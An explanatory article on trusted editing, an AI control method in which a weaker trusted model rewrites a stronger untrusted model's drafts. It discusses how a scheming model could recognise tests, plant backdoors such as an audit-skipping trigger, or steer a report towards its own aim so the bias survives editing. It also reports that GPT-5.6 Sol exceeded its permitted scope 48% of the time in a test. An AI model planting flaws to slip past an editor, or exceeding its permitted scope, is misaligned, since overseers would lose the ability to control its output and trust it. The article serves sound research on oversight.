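# How it can fail when a weaker trusted AI model edits a stronger model's output

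## What the editor is asked to do, and what counts as failure

Trusted editing is a way to get useful work from an AI model that its developer does not fully trust. That model (the strong model) writes a draft, such as a program or a report. A weaker model that the developer does trust (the editor) rewrites the draft, and only the rewritten version is used. *AI Control*, a paper from December 2023, proposed the technique under that name. Code is the usual example because running a program can show whether it works, but a developer could treat a contract or a spreadsheet the same way.

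### Why trust the weaker model

The weaker model has the last word on the stronger model's output because a developer can better establish whether the weaker one is trustworthy. This reverses the practice in most offices, where the senior person corrects the junior one.

A model that meant to deceive its developer would need to recognise when it was being tested, work out what the testers wanted to see, and behave well until misbehaving would serve its goals. A developer can measure those abilities. A model that clearly lacks them cannot carry out such a plan, so its good behaviour in tests is probably genuine. A model that has them may still be well-meaning, but good test results are not enough to show that, because a deceptive model would have produced the same ones. "Trusted" therefore means only that the developer is confident the model is not working against it, not that the model is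 competent. A model can be untrusted without having done anything wrong.

Observed behaviour is not enough to show which model to trust. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for its flagship model in September 2026, describes a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. The older and weaker GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while Astra never did. This result favours trusting Astra, but OpenAI concedes that evaluation awareness, meaning a model's ability to recognise a test, limits what its alignment results show. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, also write that current models can often detect tests, which makes the results less trustworthy.

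By contrast, the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was better at complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits and less reliable in explaining what it had done, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI held it back and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, Bloomberg reports in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

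Sol's 48% also shows that a model should not be trusted just because it is weak. The developer needs reasons to think the editor is not scheming, and Casper and Mindermann list the unverified alignment of AI overseers as a core gap in research. The failures below can all happen even if the editor is honest.

Developers want the strong model's work because it is better. On OSWorld 2.0, a set of tasks in operating a computer, OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for Astra at roughly 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for Sol at roughly 75 minutes. If a trusted model could match the strong one, the developer would use the trusted model instead. This difference in skill on the task, called the capability gap, also causes most of the problems with the arrangement, because the editor has to improve work that it could not have produced.

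### One edit from start to finish

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested a simple version of the procedure on 116 medium and hard programming problems. One model received the problem, with any starter code, and wrote a solution in Python. A second model received the same problem and that solution. It was told to look for bugs, faulty logic, missing edge cases and inefficiencies, and then to return "either the original if it is correct, or an improved version". It could not run the code and had to return the program without any explanation. The researchers call this second model a reviewer, but it is an editor in the sense used here because it returns a complete program. They ran the returned program against tests that neither model had seen.

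In trusted editing, the editor must also remove anything that looks like it could do harm, whether or not it affects the answer.

A small invented task gives a feel for what the editor faces. Suppose the job is to write a function that decides whether two hotel bookings clash, and the strong model's draft contains this line:

`clash = a.start < b.end and b.start < a.end`

Suppose a stronger model drafts a line of code that uses `<` to check whether two hotel bookings clash. If one guest leaves on the 5th and another arrives that day, they can have the same room, so the draft is right to report no clash. An editor worried about boundary cases might change each `<` to `<=`. The code would still run and would look more careful, but it would reject valid bookings. If the bookings were for a crane hired by whole days, with the last day included, the draft would be wrong and the same change would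 fix it. The editor can't tell from the line alone which case applies. It needs a specification, a statement of what the output must do that doesn't depend on the draft, with enough detail to cover bookings that end and start on the same day.

### Two duties, and no marks in the margin

The editor has to keep what is useful in the draft and remove what is harmful. Either is easy alone, since the editor can keep everything useful by returning the draft unchanged, or remove everything harmful by discarding it and starting again. Starting again leaves the developer with the weaker model's work, which it could have had without the strong model. To do both, the editor has to work out which parts are useful and which are harmful without being told.

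A model being trained to repair code faces the same two demands but gets far more help in meeting them. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) describes a "do no harm" rule that rewards the repairing model only if it fixes a known failure and breaks no test that the program used to pass. The model starts from a test that the program fails, and the researchers have a list of the tests that the program already passes. In trusted editing, by contrast, the most important flaw is one that no available test reveals.

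*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) gives a rough measure of how much it helps an editor to be told what is wrong. Several of Anthropic's models tried five times to repair each of 25 faulty code changes. Haiku, the cheapest, repaired 26% when working alone and 69% when given the results of an outside check that identified the fault. The more expensive Fable went from 45% to 93%. So the stronger model did worse without this information than the cheaper one did with it. The information helped mostly when the code did not reveal the rule it broke. When the fault was visible in the code, the models working alone repaired 14 or 15 out of 15. The faults were ordinary rule violations, not sabotage, but any editor that has only a task description and a draft lacks the same kind of information.

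### What editing is not

In code review, as Xiang and colleagues describe it, a second engineer chooses to ship a change as it stands, edit it lightly or reject it. The light edit overlaps slightly with the editor's job, but pure review and pure editing differ in two important ways. A reviewer who approves a draft passes on the strong model's exact text, including any flaws the reviewer missed. An editor can disturb a flaw without noticing it, which is a large part of the case for editing. But an editor with instructions like the ones above can't refuse a draft as a reviewer can, and has to hand over something however little of the draft it understood.

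Trusted editing also differs from supervising a model's training, so results about training do not carry over. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) trained strong models on answers supplied by weak ones. When GPT-4 learned from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two on language tasks. On predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, strong models usually recovered only about a tenth. The hopeful reading is that the strong model already knows a good deal about the task, and the weak supervisor only has to draw it out. In that setting, the strong model produces the final answer and can do better than its supervisor. In trusted editing, the weaker model produces the final answer. The strong model learns nothing from the edit, and if the editor misunderstands the draft, the user receives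 an answer based on that misunderstanding.

### Four outcomes

Take each draft as right or wrong, and each edited version likewise.

| | Edited version right | Edited version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Draft right | Right and kept | Right and broken: a regression |
| Draft wrong | Wrong and fixed: a fix | Wrong and left wrong |

Let $p$ be the share of drafts that are right, $r$ the share of right drafts that the editor breaks, and $f$ the share of wrong drafts that it fixes. The share of right outputs after editing is

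$$p(1-r) + (1-p)f$$

and this is higher than $p$ only when $(1-p)f > pr$. If the strong model is right nine times in ten, the editor must fix wrong drafts at more than nine times the rate at which it breaks right ones, merely to avoid making things worse. When Xiang and colleagues had the weaker of their two models edit the stronger one's 116 drafts, the counts work out at 93 kept, 13 broken, 3 fixed and 7 left wrong. A developer might accept a loss like that as the price of removing something dangerous. It should know that it is paying.

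In most experiments, "right" means that the program passed the tests. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), researchers planted bugs in working programs and asked models to remove them. In one case, the model removed both the planted bug and a second defect that had been in the supposedly correct program all along, but that the original tests had never exercised. A draft with a flaw like that counts as right in the table, and an editor that leaves the flaw in place gets credit for keeping the draft right.

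### Four failures

A hidden flaw is a defect in the draft that ordinary use and tests do not reveal. If it is still there after the edit, it is a *surviving flaw*. The flaw may be a vulnerability, which lets an attacker make software do what it should not. A vulnerability that someone put there on purpose for later use is a backdoor. Perfect behaviour preservation means that the edited code gives the same result as the draft on every input, so it preserves these flaws too.

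*Discarded correct work* is the loss of something the draft already had right. The editor may delete a check whose purpose it does not see, or replace a fast method with a slow one that it finds easier to follow. This is a result of over-correction, the habit of changing parts that needed no change. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* shows an extreme form, in which the model regenerated an entire function and left none of the original faulty lines to compare with the repair. Such damage is not always rare. *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a regression rate of 21.7 to 29.4% for simply prompting a model to correct a program.

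A *new bug* is a defect that the draft did not have. It often accompanies discarded work, when the editor replaces a good line with a bad one, but it can also accompany a successful repair. In another example from *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, the model made every correction the researchers were looking for, but the program still failed because the model had also rewritten sound code and broken it. New bugs can be security holes. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) studied AI models repeatedly repairing configuration code, the files that set up servers and networks, and found that some rounds of repair removed protections that the previous version had.

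The table doesn't cover the last failure, a *surviving aim*. Suppose the draft is a report that recommends a supplier. Every sentence in it is true, but the strong model has chosen the criteria so that one particular supplier comes out ahead, for reasons of its own. The editor tidies the prose, checks the sums and passes on the recommendation. The edit adds no false statements, but the report still serves the strong model's aim.

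### Accidents and sabotage

Nearly all the available measurements concern accidental flaws in honest drafts. The models in the experiment by Xiang and colleagues were trying to solve the problems, so their errors were unintentional. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* uses deliberately planted bugs, but the researchers planted them to measure repair, which is different from a strong model choosing a flaw because its particular editor is likely to miss it.

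The difference between accidental and deliberate flaws limits the evidence on surviving flaws most of all. Accidental mistakes can occur anywhere, including places where they are easy to see. A saboteur would avoid those places, so an editor's success with accidental mistakes probably overstates how well it would catch deliberate flaws. Average catch rates are also less informative for sabotage, because the harm from accidents is roughly proportional to the number that get through, while a single backdoor may be enough for a saboteur. If an editor caught 95% of deliberate flaws and the strong model tried 20 times, the chance of at least one getting through would be $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%, assuming that the attempts were independent.

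Figures for broken work and new bugs should carry over better. Even a strong model with bad intentions would presumably produce sound drafts most of the time, and the editor would damage those just as it damages other sound drafts. If the figures are off, the likely reason is a difference in instructions, since an editor told to look for sabotage may well change more, and so break more, than one told to look for bugs.

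## The case for editing, even when the editor misses the problem

A reviewer can stop a flaw only by recognising it, and a weaker model reviewing a stronger one will often fail to, because the stronger model's output may contain kinds of flaw that the weaker one has never encountered. An editor may remove such a flaw without recognising it, because it rewrites the passage in its own way, usually more plainly, and a flaw that depended on the draft's exact form may be lost.

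Editing makes a saboteur's job harder. A hidden flaw has to look innocent to get past a reviewer, and with an editor it also has to keep working after another model has rewritten the code.

### Removal without recognition

Computer security already relies on this idea. The Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, publishes security rules for government departments. According to GCSB's *Data Import and Export*, converting data from one format to another can destroy most malicious active content, which is code that can run when someone opens a file. One example in GCSB's *Content Filtering* is converting an Excel spreadsheet to a plain list of values. A spreadsheet can contain a macro, a small program that runs inside it. A plain list of values cannot, so the conversion removes the macro whether or not anyone suspected it was there.

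GCSB rates this above a lighter treatment called sanitisation, which removes or alters the active parts of a file and leaves the rest as intact as possible. By analogy, an editor that rewrites everything should be safer than one that cuts only what looks wrong, though heavier rewriting also loses more good work.

The analogy with file conversion is limited. Conversion separates data from the format that presents it, so it helps when the danger is in the format, but a false figure in a spreadsheet is still false in a plain list. Program code can't be separated this way, because harmful lines are the same kind of thing as useful ones. Translating code into a safer programming language is closer to file conversion, since the new language can rule out some kinds of error.

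### Three ways to lose a flaw

Suppose a company asks for a program that picks 50 of this quarter's expense claims at random for an audit.

The editor may remove a flaw without noticing it by replacing an odd construction with a standard one. Suppose the draft chooses claims with its own ten-line routine, which can never choose the last claim in the list. To shorten the code, the editor replaces the routine with `random.sample(claims, 50)`, a standard Python function that gives every claim the same chance.

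The editor may also delete code that has no clear purpose. If the draft skips any claim whose description ends in two spaces, nothing in the task explains that line, so an editor aiming for simple code has a reason to delete it, even if it doesn't realize that an employee could type two spaces to keep a claim out of the audit. Backdoors seem especially likely to be removed this way, because they usually need a trigger that is unrelated to the program's intended job. But legitimate code can look just as pointless to an editor that doesn't know why it is there.

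The most thorough option is for the editor to write its own program from the task description, taking at most the general approach from the strong model. No line of the draft can then survive through copying. Ignoring the draft entirely would waste the strong model's work, so it is better for the editor to use the strong model's ideas while writing every line itself.

### Small models that corrected larger ones

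Before anyone proposed trusted editing, researchers were already training small models to correct larger ones, mostly to improve answers rather than to guard against sabotage. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) describes an early version by Welleck and colleagues, who trained a second model to correct the answers that the first model generated. The corrector also worked on a larger generator, about as well as a new corrector trained for that generator.

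In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained editors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a rough measure of its size). They used these editors to correct answers from 11 other models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, which were among the strongest of their day. The editor received a question and the larger model's answer, and returned a corrected answer. Ji and colleagues argue that a small model can do this because it only has to improve an answer rather than produce one.

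The researchers first taught the editor to copy answers, then trained it on examples that each held a question, an original answer and a corrected one. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators wrote the corrections, and they left an answer alone if it already met the guidelines. The small editor had therefore learned from teachers much more capable than itself, including GPT-4, so the results don't show that a 7-billion-parameter model worked out for itself how to improve GPT-4.

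For helpfulness and harmlessness, judges compared each edited answer with the original. The score is the share of comparisons that the edited answer won, minus the share that it lost. The figures for code and mathematics are gains on standard sets of problems. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter editor:

| Measure | Average over 11 models | On GPT-4's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, on two sets of safety questions | 21.9% | 17.5% |
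| Harmlessness, on the same questions | 23.8% | 26.9% |
| Code | 2.9% | 1.89% |
| Mathematics | 5.8% | 0.11% |

(The paper's abstract gives a helpfulness gain of 68.9%, which is the average for a set of emotional conversations and a set of dialogue summaries.)

Some of the gain in helpfulness came from longer answers. GPT-4 often refused these questions outright, and the editor added an explanation or a warning. The average length of GPT-4's answers rose from about 80 to 128, and that of Claude 2's from 26 to 90. Length can't explain all of the gain, since the editor shortened the answers of several other models and still improved them on most measures. But for three of the 11 models, helpfulness fell on one of the two question sets.

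*Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) corrects the answer while it is being written. The larger model writes a sentence, the editor copies or rewrites it, and the larger model continues from the edited text. With a 2-billion-parameter editor, Llama2-70B-chat gained 41.2% in helpfulness and 36.0% in harmlessness. Both figures come from round seven of the correction process, and results varied widely between rounds. In six of the seven earlier readings, the edited answers were more harmful than the originals, by as much as 32.7%. The gain in helpfulness peaked at 76.1% and had fallen to 9.9% by round ten. Lou and colleagues attribute the swings to unstable evaluation and the later fall in helpfulness to long-winded answers.

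The mathematics results are steadier. An editor with 8 billion parameters raised the accuracy of Llama3-70B-Instruct by 3.5%, and an editor as large as Llama3-70B-Instruct itself raised it by only slightly more, about 3.6% after 15 rounds. The editor's size probably made little difference because Llama3-70B-Instruct did most of the reasoning itself, continuing from each corrected step. Trusted editing deliberately prevents the strong model from doing this, because a model that sees each edit and writes the next sentence can also respond to the edits. Developers want to avoid that if the model may be working against them.

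### Why tone is easier to fix than substance

In the table above, the same editor that made GPT-4's answers much less harmful barely improved its mathematics. One reason is that harmful wording is usually visible in the answer, and the same fix nearly always works. Ji and colleagues observe that safety is easier to assess than helpfulness and can be improved simply by refusing. In one of their examples, a user asks how to traumatise someone without getting arrested, and a small model answers with a list. The editor needed to understand only the list's subject to replace it with a reply saying that hurting people is wrong and that it is better to talk.

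An editor can also improve a draft's tone without finding an error in it. When a parent complained that a daughter had watched forbidden videos, one draft said to take away her tablet. The editor recommended a calm conversation instead. It only had to change the tone, and almost any kinder answer would have been good enough.

No remedy like that works for a program, because a refusal is useless to someone who needs the program, and a wrong line is still wrong when it is reworded to sound more careful. The editor has to make a specific change to a specific part of the code. Lou and colleagues say something similar about mathematics, where finding the exact location of an error is usually the main part of correcting it. This is a problem for the argument that editing can help even when the editor doesn't find the error.

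The results for code may also be small because the editor mostly left the code alone. Ji and colleagues attribute their editors' performance on unfamiliar tasks partly to the editors' tendency to copy the draft when a question is unlike their training data. Copying is sensible when a stronger model wrote the draft honestly, and it probably explains why the editor did no damage. But the editor would usually have copied a hidden flaw as well.

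### Strong instructions, weaker hands

If an editor working from a finished draft tends to copy it, a developer could withhold the draft and have the strong model give the weaker one only instructions. Hanmongkolchai (2025), in *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique*, tried this for copyright reasons rather than safety. Strong coding models may reproduce copyrighted code from their training data, so he wanted the code written by models with more carefully chosen data. The method adapts an old practice in which one team studies a competitor's product and writes a specification, and a second team that has never seen the product builds from the specification alone.

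The test used 105 problems in editing Python code. Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the strong model, inserted comments into the existing code to explain step by step what to change. A weaker model then received the commented code with the task description and made the edits. The scores are the percentage of single attempts that passed all the tests, using the more detailed version of each task:

| Editor | Working alone | With Gemini's comments |
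|---|---|---|
| Comma | 9.14 | 21.24 |
| StarCoder2 | 35.10 | 42.05 |
| Phi-4 | 54.71 | 68.67 |

Gemini alone scored 57.66, so Phi-4 following Gemini's comments did better than Gemini. This is weaker evidence of Phi-4's ability than it seems, because Gemini could evidently solve far more problems than its single-attempt score suggests. Given 20 attempts at each problem, Gemini alone solved 94.29% at least once, and the pair solved 72.38%. Guidance also couldn't make up for a very weak editor, since Comma still failed almost four times in five.

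Later work with newer models found larger gains. In *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had one model write a short, numbered, code-free plan and another write the program. On 175 competition-style problems, plans by GPT-5.6 Sol raised the success rate of Qwen3-4B, which has only 4 billion parameters, from 24.57% to 50.10%. Sol's plans also raised the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8-27B from 58.29% to 71.05%, above the 66.86% Sol scored when it wrote both the plan and the code. The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, so Sol's figure is probably well below its best. The gains were smaller on a second set of problems, which asked for single functions that obey strict rules. Qwen3-4B rose from 24.88% to 34.56%, while Sol scored 41.17% doing both jobs.

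How a developer passes on the strong model's knowledge may also matter. *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) also found that weak models did better with a strong model's plans than with their own, and that the gain was larger when both models came from the same family. *Review Beats Planning* (2026) instead favours having the coding model write first and another model then report specific bugs. It suggests this works better because plans are abstract, while a bug report is easier to act on and leaves the coder's own structure in place. This order has another advantage for trusted editing. The editor writes the original program, so the strong model could introduce a flaw only by requesting a change, which the editor or a person could at least question.

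A weak model can write much better with guidance than alone, and sometimes about as well as the model guiding it, if it has the skill to follow the instructions. This answers the worry that a weak editor that writes every line must produce weak work. It doesn't yet show that the strong model's flaws won't carry over into the editor's text.

### Where the rewrite has to differ

However, a rewrite removes a flaw the editor hasn't recognised only if it happens to change whatever causes the flaw. An editor can change every name, split every long function and replace half the code with standard tools, and still keep an incorrect comparison.

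Let $c$ be the chance that the editor recognises a given flaw and removes it. If it doesn't recognise the flaw, let $d$ be the chance that it changes what the code does at that point anyway, and $h$ the chance that such a change removes the flaw. The flaw disappears with probability

$$c + (1-c)\,d\,h$$

A reviewer that is equally good at spotting flaws catches only a fraction $c$ of them. With invented figures of $c = 0.3$, $d = 0.6$ and $h = 0.5$, editing removes 51% of flaws and review catches 30%. If $d$ is 0.1, editing removes 33.5%, only slightly more than review catches. The experiments above measured whether programs passed tests or whether judges liked answers, so they don't give values of $d$ or $h$ for hidden flaws.

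We can't safely assume that $d$ is high. In the expense claims example, the draft might collect only claims dated before the last day of the quarter, so that no claim from the last day can reach the audit. The line is short and ordinary, so the editor has no odd construction to replace, and its purpose is obvious, so the editor won't drop it. Writing the line from scratch, based on the words "this quarter's claims", would probably fix it, unless the strong model's plan also limited collection to claims from before the last day.

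Hanmongkolchai gives a harmless example of this. One task asked for a function to check whether a password contains a special character. Working alone, Phi-4 used Python's standard set of punctuation marks. Gemini's comments offered a shorter list as an example, and Phi-4, StarCoder2 and Comma all used exactly that list. As a result, Phi-4's guided version no longer counted a question mark as a special character. Gemini's suggestion wasn't malicious, but it led the editor, Phi-4, to use a worse answer than the one it had produced alone.

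Working alone on the same task, Comma had wrongly checked for lowercase letters, and the comments corrected that part of its code. Guidance helps because the editor follows it, but the editor also follows the bad parts. Wang and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. Qwen3.8-27B fell from 58.29% to 50.86% when it worked from the plans of an older model, Qwen3.5-27B. Even Sol dropped from 65.71% without a plan to 60.00% with plans by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Both coders were also given the original task, so they could have ignored the plans.

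Where the instructions leave a detail open, the editor has to supply its own. In a separate trial by Hanmongkolchai, GPT-4o mini wrote comments that described a famous shortcut for calculating an inverse square root and mentioned a "magic number" without giving it. StarCoder2 filled in the right number from memory and wrote a version that looked less like the famous one than its unaided attempt did. Comma produced nonsense from the same comments. An editor's own version is only useful where the editor can write a good one, which is also where it has the best chance of spotting the flaw.

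A developer can make the editor depart from the draft more often. Ji and colleagues found that as they strengthened a pattern in their editor's internal activity, the editor went from copying the answer outright to rewriting it heavily. But this controls only how much the editor changes, and someone would have to know where a hidden flaw was to aim the changes at it.

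## Why a hidden flaw can survive a faithful rewrite

Developers usually want an edited program to behave the same way as the draft, which is sensible if the draft is correct. But a flaw in the draft is part of its behavior, so an editor that preserves that behavior perfectly also preserves the flaw.

### A refund on the thirtieth day

Suppose a shop refunds the full price of anything a customer returns up to and including the thirtieth day after delivery, and nothing after that. The strong model drafts this function and makes an honest slip:

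```python
def refund(p, d):
    if d < 30:
        return p
    return 0
```

The developer's tests try returns on days 1, 29, 31 and 90, and the draft passes all four. The editor finds the code terse and rewrites it:

```python
REFUND_WINDOW_DAYS = 30

def refund(price, days_since_delivery):
    window_has_closed = days_since_delivery >= REFUND_WINDOW_DAYS
    return 0 if window_has_closed else price
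```

For an item that cost £100, the two versions and the shop's policy give these refunds:

| Day of return | Draft | Edited version | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £100 | £100 | £100 |
| 29 | £100 | £100 | £100 |
| 30 | £0 | £0 | £100 |
| 31 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| 90 | £0 | £0 | £0 |

The edited version passes the same four tests and still refuses a refund on day 30, even though the editor changed nearly every line. The comparison now points the other way, and the variables have new names. The rewrite has probably made the mistake harder to find, since a reader who sees `window_has_closed` will tend to assume that someone has thought about when the window closes.

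In general terms, let $D(x)$ be the draft's result on an input $x$, $E(x)$ the edited version's result, and $S(x)$ the result that the specification requires. The flaw is the set of inputs on which the draft is wrong:

$$F = \{x : D(x) \neq S(x)\}$$

Under perfect behaviour preservation, $E(x) = D(x)$ for every $x$, so the edited version is wrong on every input in $F$ and on no others. To remove the flaw without breaking anything, the editor has to produce

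$$E(x) = \begin{cases} S(x) & \text{if } x \in F \\ D(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the refund function, $F$ contains a single day. On every other day, the draft, the faithful rewrite and the correct program all agree, so the conflict between preserving the draft and correcting it is easy to overlook. Tests expose it only if one of them uses an input in $F$.

An editor that changes the program's behaviour by accident might fix day 30, but it is far more likely to break a day that was already right. To remove the flaw reliably, the editor has to know what should happen on day 30. The shop's policy covers this case, and an editor that read it closely would have caught the mistake. But real programs have many inputs that no written rule covers, and for those the editor has to work out the right result from what the code is for.

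### What survives a change of language

Translating a program into another language is about as thorough as a faithful rewrite can get, because the translator has to rewrite every line while keeping the behaviour the same. *When Code Crosses Borders* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures how translation affects security flaws.

One study used 720 files of code, 85% of them from real projects. Of these, 240 contained a known vulnerability, and the other 480 contained one that someone had already patched. Five models translated the files from Java and PHP into Python and Go, and from C and C++ into Rust, producing 6,000 translations. The prompt gave no advice about security. Two security researchers then judged each translation, with a third brought in when they disagreed. The reviewers knew where the vulnerability or patch was in the original.

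The preservation rate is the share of translations of vulnerable files in which the vulnerability was still there. The introduction rate is the share of translations of patched files in which the protection was lost or weakened. These are the averages over the five models:

| Type of flaw | Preserved | Introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate checking of input | 81.0% | 31.7% |
| Exposure of sensitive information | 78.0% | 39.3% |
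| Access to files outside the permitted folder | 73.0% | 39.7% |
| Input that a database runs as a command | 70.0% | 43.0% |
| Input that the program runs as code | 62.0% | 37.7% |
| Input that runs as a script in another user's browser | 61.0% | 48.7% |
| Reading or writing outside the allotted memory | 54.7% | 15.3% |
| Using memory after releasing it | 54.3% | 21.0% |
| All types | 65.4% | 36.9% |

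The 81.0% figure needs some care because it rests on only 20 vulnerable source files, each translated into two languages by five models, and the five models' separate rates average 80.0%. Two other averages in the preservation column are also off by a point or two. These differences are too small to change the overall finding that around two thirds of the flaws survived a rewrite in which the models could not copy any line unchanged.

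Chang and colleagues explain the input-checking result by saying that models reproduce the form of a check without working out whether the check is adequate. That fits the refund example. A check that lets too much through still looks like a check, and a competent translator will produce an equally tidy version that lets the same things through.

The same numbers also give some support to the case for editing. Roughly 35% of the flaws disappeared even though nobody had asked the models to look for any. This is the closest thing to a measurement of how often a rewrite removes a flaw that nobody has pointed out, though it can't show how many of those flaws the models recognised. It may also overstate how well editing removes flaws, because only 63.3% of all the translations worked correctly and the preservation rates include the ones that didn't. Some of the flaws may have disappeared because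 the program around them stopped working.

The introduction rate matters here too, because a developer doesn't know in advance which drafts are vulnerable. If a share $q$ of the files is vulnerable before translation, then the share that is vulnerable afterwards is

$$0.654q + 0.369(1-q)$$

On these figures, translating every file would make a collection safer only if more than about 52% of the files were vulnerable to begin with. Chang and colleagues chose files in which security depends on a few particular lines, so ordinary code would probably lose its protections less often in translation.

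Skill at translation had mixed effects. GPT-4o preserved 62.8% of flaws, somewhat fewer than the smaller and less capable GPT-4o mini, which preserved 68.6%. Qwen2.5-Coder, a model specialised for code, translated slightly more files correctly than GPT-4o mini and introduced fewer flaws, but it preserved 71.9% of existing flaws, the most of the five models. This would fit a model that had become more faithful without becoming better at judging what it copies. However, one model is weak evidence, and the three strongest translators in the study also preserved the fewest flaws.

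Warnings helped a little. When the researchers added general security advice to the prompt, GPT-4o mini introduced 25.4% fewer flaws and DeepSeek-V3 11.2% fewer. They then collected 128 reports on earlier translation mistakes and had a search program add up to three reports about similar code to the prompt. The reductions grew to 32.8% and 33.3%. They ran this test on 67 samples and counted only introduced flaws, so it doesn't show whether such reports would help a model drop a flaw already in the original. They may not help, because the search finds code that resembles a past mistake, and a hidden flaw in a draft may not resemble any.

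People also had trouble seeing the flaws. Thirty developers examined eight translated samples and judged 49.6% correctly on average. If the question was whether each sample was vulnerable, guessing would have worked about as well. Senior developers reached 67.2% and averaged 639 seconds, compared with 245 for juniors. A person checking the editor's output is therefore likely to miss many flaws.

### Writing afresh instead of rewriting

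The flaws in the translation study survived partly because the models were trying to reproduce the original. *SoK* (2025), a survey of security in AI coding tools that adds its own experiments, suggests what happens when a model is under less pressure to do so. The researchers took 200 short vulnerable functions from real software and their patched versions. They showed models one version or the other as context and had them generate code, using prompts that ranged from loosely imitating the example's style to closely copying its pattern.

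Models that had seen the vulnerable version reproduced flaws only 1.0 to 5.5% more often than models that had seen the patched one, a difference that could be chance. The raw counts still lean towards some copying. The average model produced a flaw in about 48 functions only after seeing the vulnerable version, and in about 31 only after seeing the patched version.

This is encouraging for editing in which the editor takes the strong model's general approach but writes its own program, because a flaw in an example seems much less likely to carry over than a flaw in a program that the model has to reproduce. But the survey also reports that the models' baseline rate of vulnerable output was 45%, and seeing the patched version didn't lower it, so an editor that writes its own program can still introduce new flaws.

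### When the new language changes the rules

Chang and colleagues got their best results when models translated C and C++ into Rust, a newer language designed to prevent memory errors. The introduction rate was 18.2%, compared with 37.6 to 42.6% for the other language pairs, and the preservation rate was 54.5%, compared with 65.7 to 75.7%.

Translating a C program into Rust can remove a flaw that nobody has identified. If a C program reads past the end of a list, it may carry on with whatever is next in memory. An ordinary Rust program stops instead. So the translation behaves differently from the original on exactly the inputs where the original misbehaves. In the terms used above, the language itself changes $E(x)$ on $F$, without the translator having to identify those inputs.

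*SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a larger scale. A verification tool that searches for inputs on which a program goes wrong found 10,375 potential flaws in 2,653 C programs, most of them short solutions to competitive programming problems. These included about 6,200 cases of access outside a list or block of memory and 2,859 arithmetic overflows. Six models then translated the programs into Rust, and three automated checkers reported no vulnerabilities in the translations.

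The checkers look for memory errors and undefined behaviour, so they miss arithmetic overflows, which are neither in Rust. An overflow happens when a number grows too large for the space the program has set aside for it. The value wraps round, so adding two large positive numbers can give a negative one. When Farrukh and colleagues read translations by hand, they found that overflows in the C programs often carried over into the Rust versions. They don't say how often, because they could examine only some of the programs and two types of flaw.

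By default, Rust stops a program when a sum overflows in debug mode, which programmers use during development, but not in the released version, because checking every sum would slow the program down. A programmer can check a particular sum with functions such as `checked_add`, but only 0.15% of the correct translations used them. The models had translated an addition in C as an addition in Rust, which was faithful but preserved the flaw.

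The other flaw Farrukh and colleagues checked by hand involves null pointers, where a program tries to use a memory address that points to nothing. In one translation, GPT-4o turned a loop that counts down into a Rust loop that never runs, so the program didn't move existing entries to make room for a new one. This left an address empty, and the program crashed when it later tried to use that address. They describe this as a C vulnerability carrying over, though by their own account the mistranslated loop caused the crash.

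One study finds that more than half of the memory flaws survive in Rust, while the other finds that almost none do. Part of the reason is probably that Rust lets programmers bypass some of its protections in sections of code marked "unsafe". Farrukh and colleagues told their models to write safe code, and between 0.89% and 4.4% of each model's translations contained unsafe sections. Chang and colleagues report that 58.3% of cases in their study failed to apply Rust's safety mechanisms, while code that kept to safe Rust introduced no vulnerabilities. The studies also used different methods, as Chang and colleagues had people compare each translation with a marked flaw in mostly real software, while Farrukh and colleagues relied mainly on automated tools and contest programs.

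A developer could therefore guard against flaws that would be wrong in any program by asking the editor to translate a C draft into safe Rust. A language's designers can rule out reading past the end of a list because that is always a mistake, but they can't rule out refusing a refund on day 30, which is a mistake under one shop's policy and correct under another's.

### Repair when the editor knows the type of flaw

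The models in the translation studies may have kept the flaws only because nobody had mentioned them. In *Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026), the prompt named the type of vulnerability and asked the model to fix it and "Preserve all original functionality". The model, a version of Google's Gemini Flash (given as 2.0 in one place in the paper and 3.0 in another), made five attempts at each of 64 known vulnerabilities in Java programs.

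Those two instructions conflict if taken literally, because the vulnerability is part of how the original program functions. A human programmer would read the second as asking them to preserve what the program is supposed to do, and the model has to work out what that is.

Al-Maamari checked whether each patch compiled, whether a known attack still worked, and whether the program passed its existing tests. One attempt timed out, which left 319 patches:

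| Outcome | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack blocked, all tests passed | 79 | 24.8% |
| Attack still worked, tests broken | 164 | 51.4% |
| Did not compile | 42 | 13.2% |
| Attack still worked, all tests passed | 33 | 10.3% |
| Attack blocked, tests broken | 1 | 0.3% |

Of the 277 patches that compiled, 197 (71%) left the program open to the attack. Al-Maamari attributes the 51.4% that failed on both counts to wrong repair strategies. In most of them, the model changed the program's behaviour without addressing the vulnerability.

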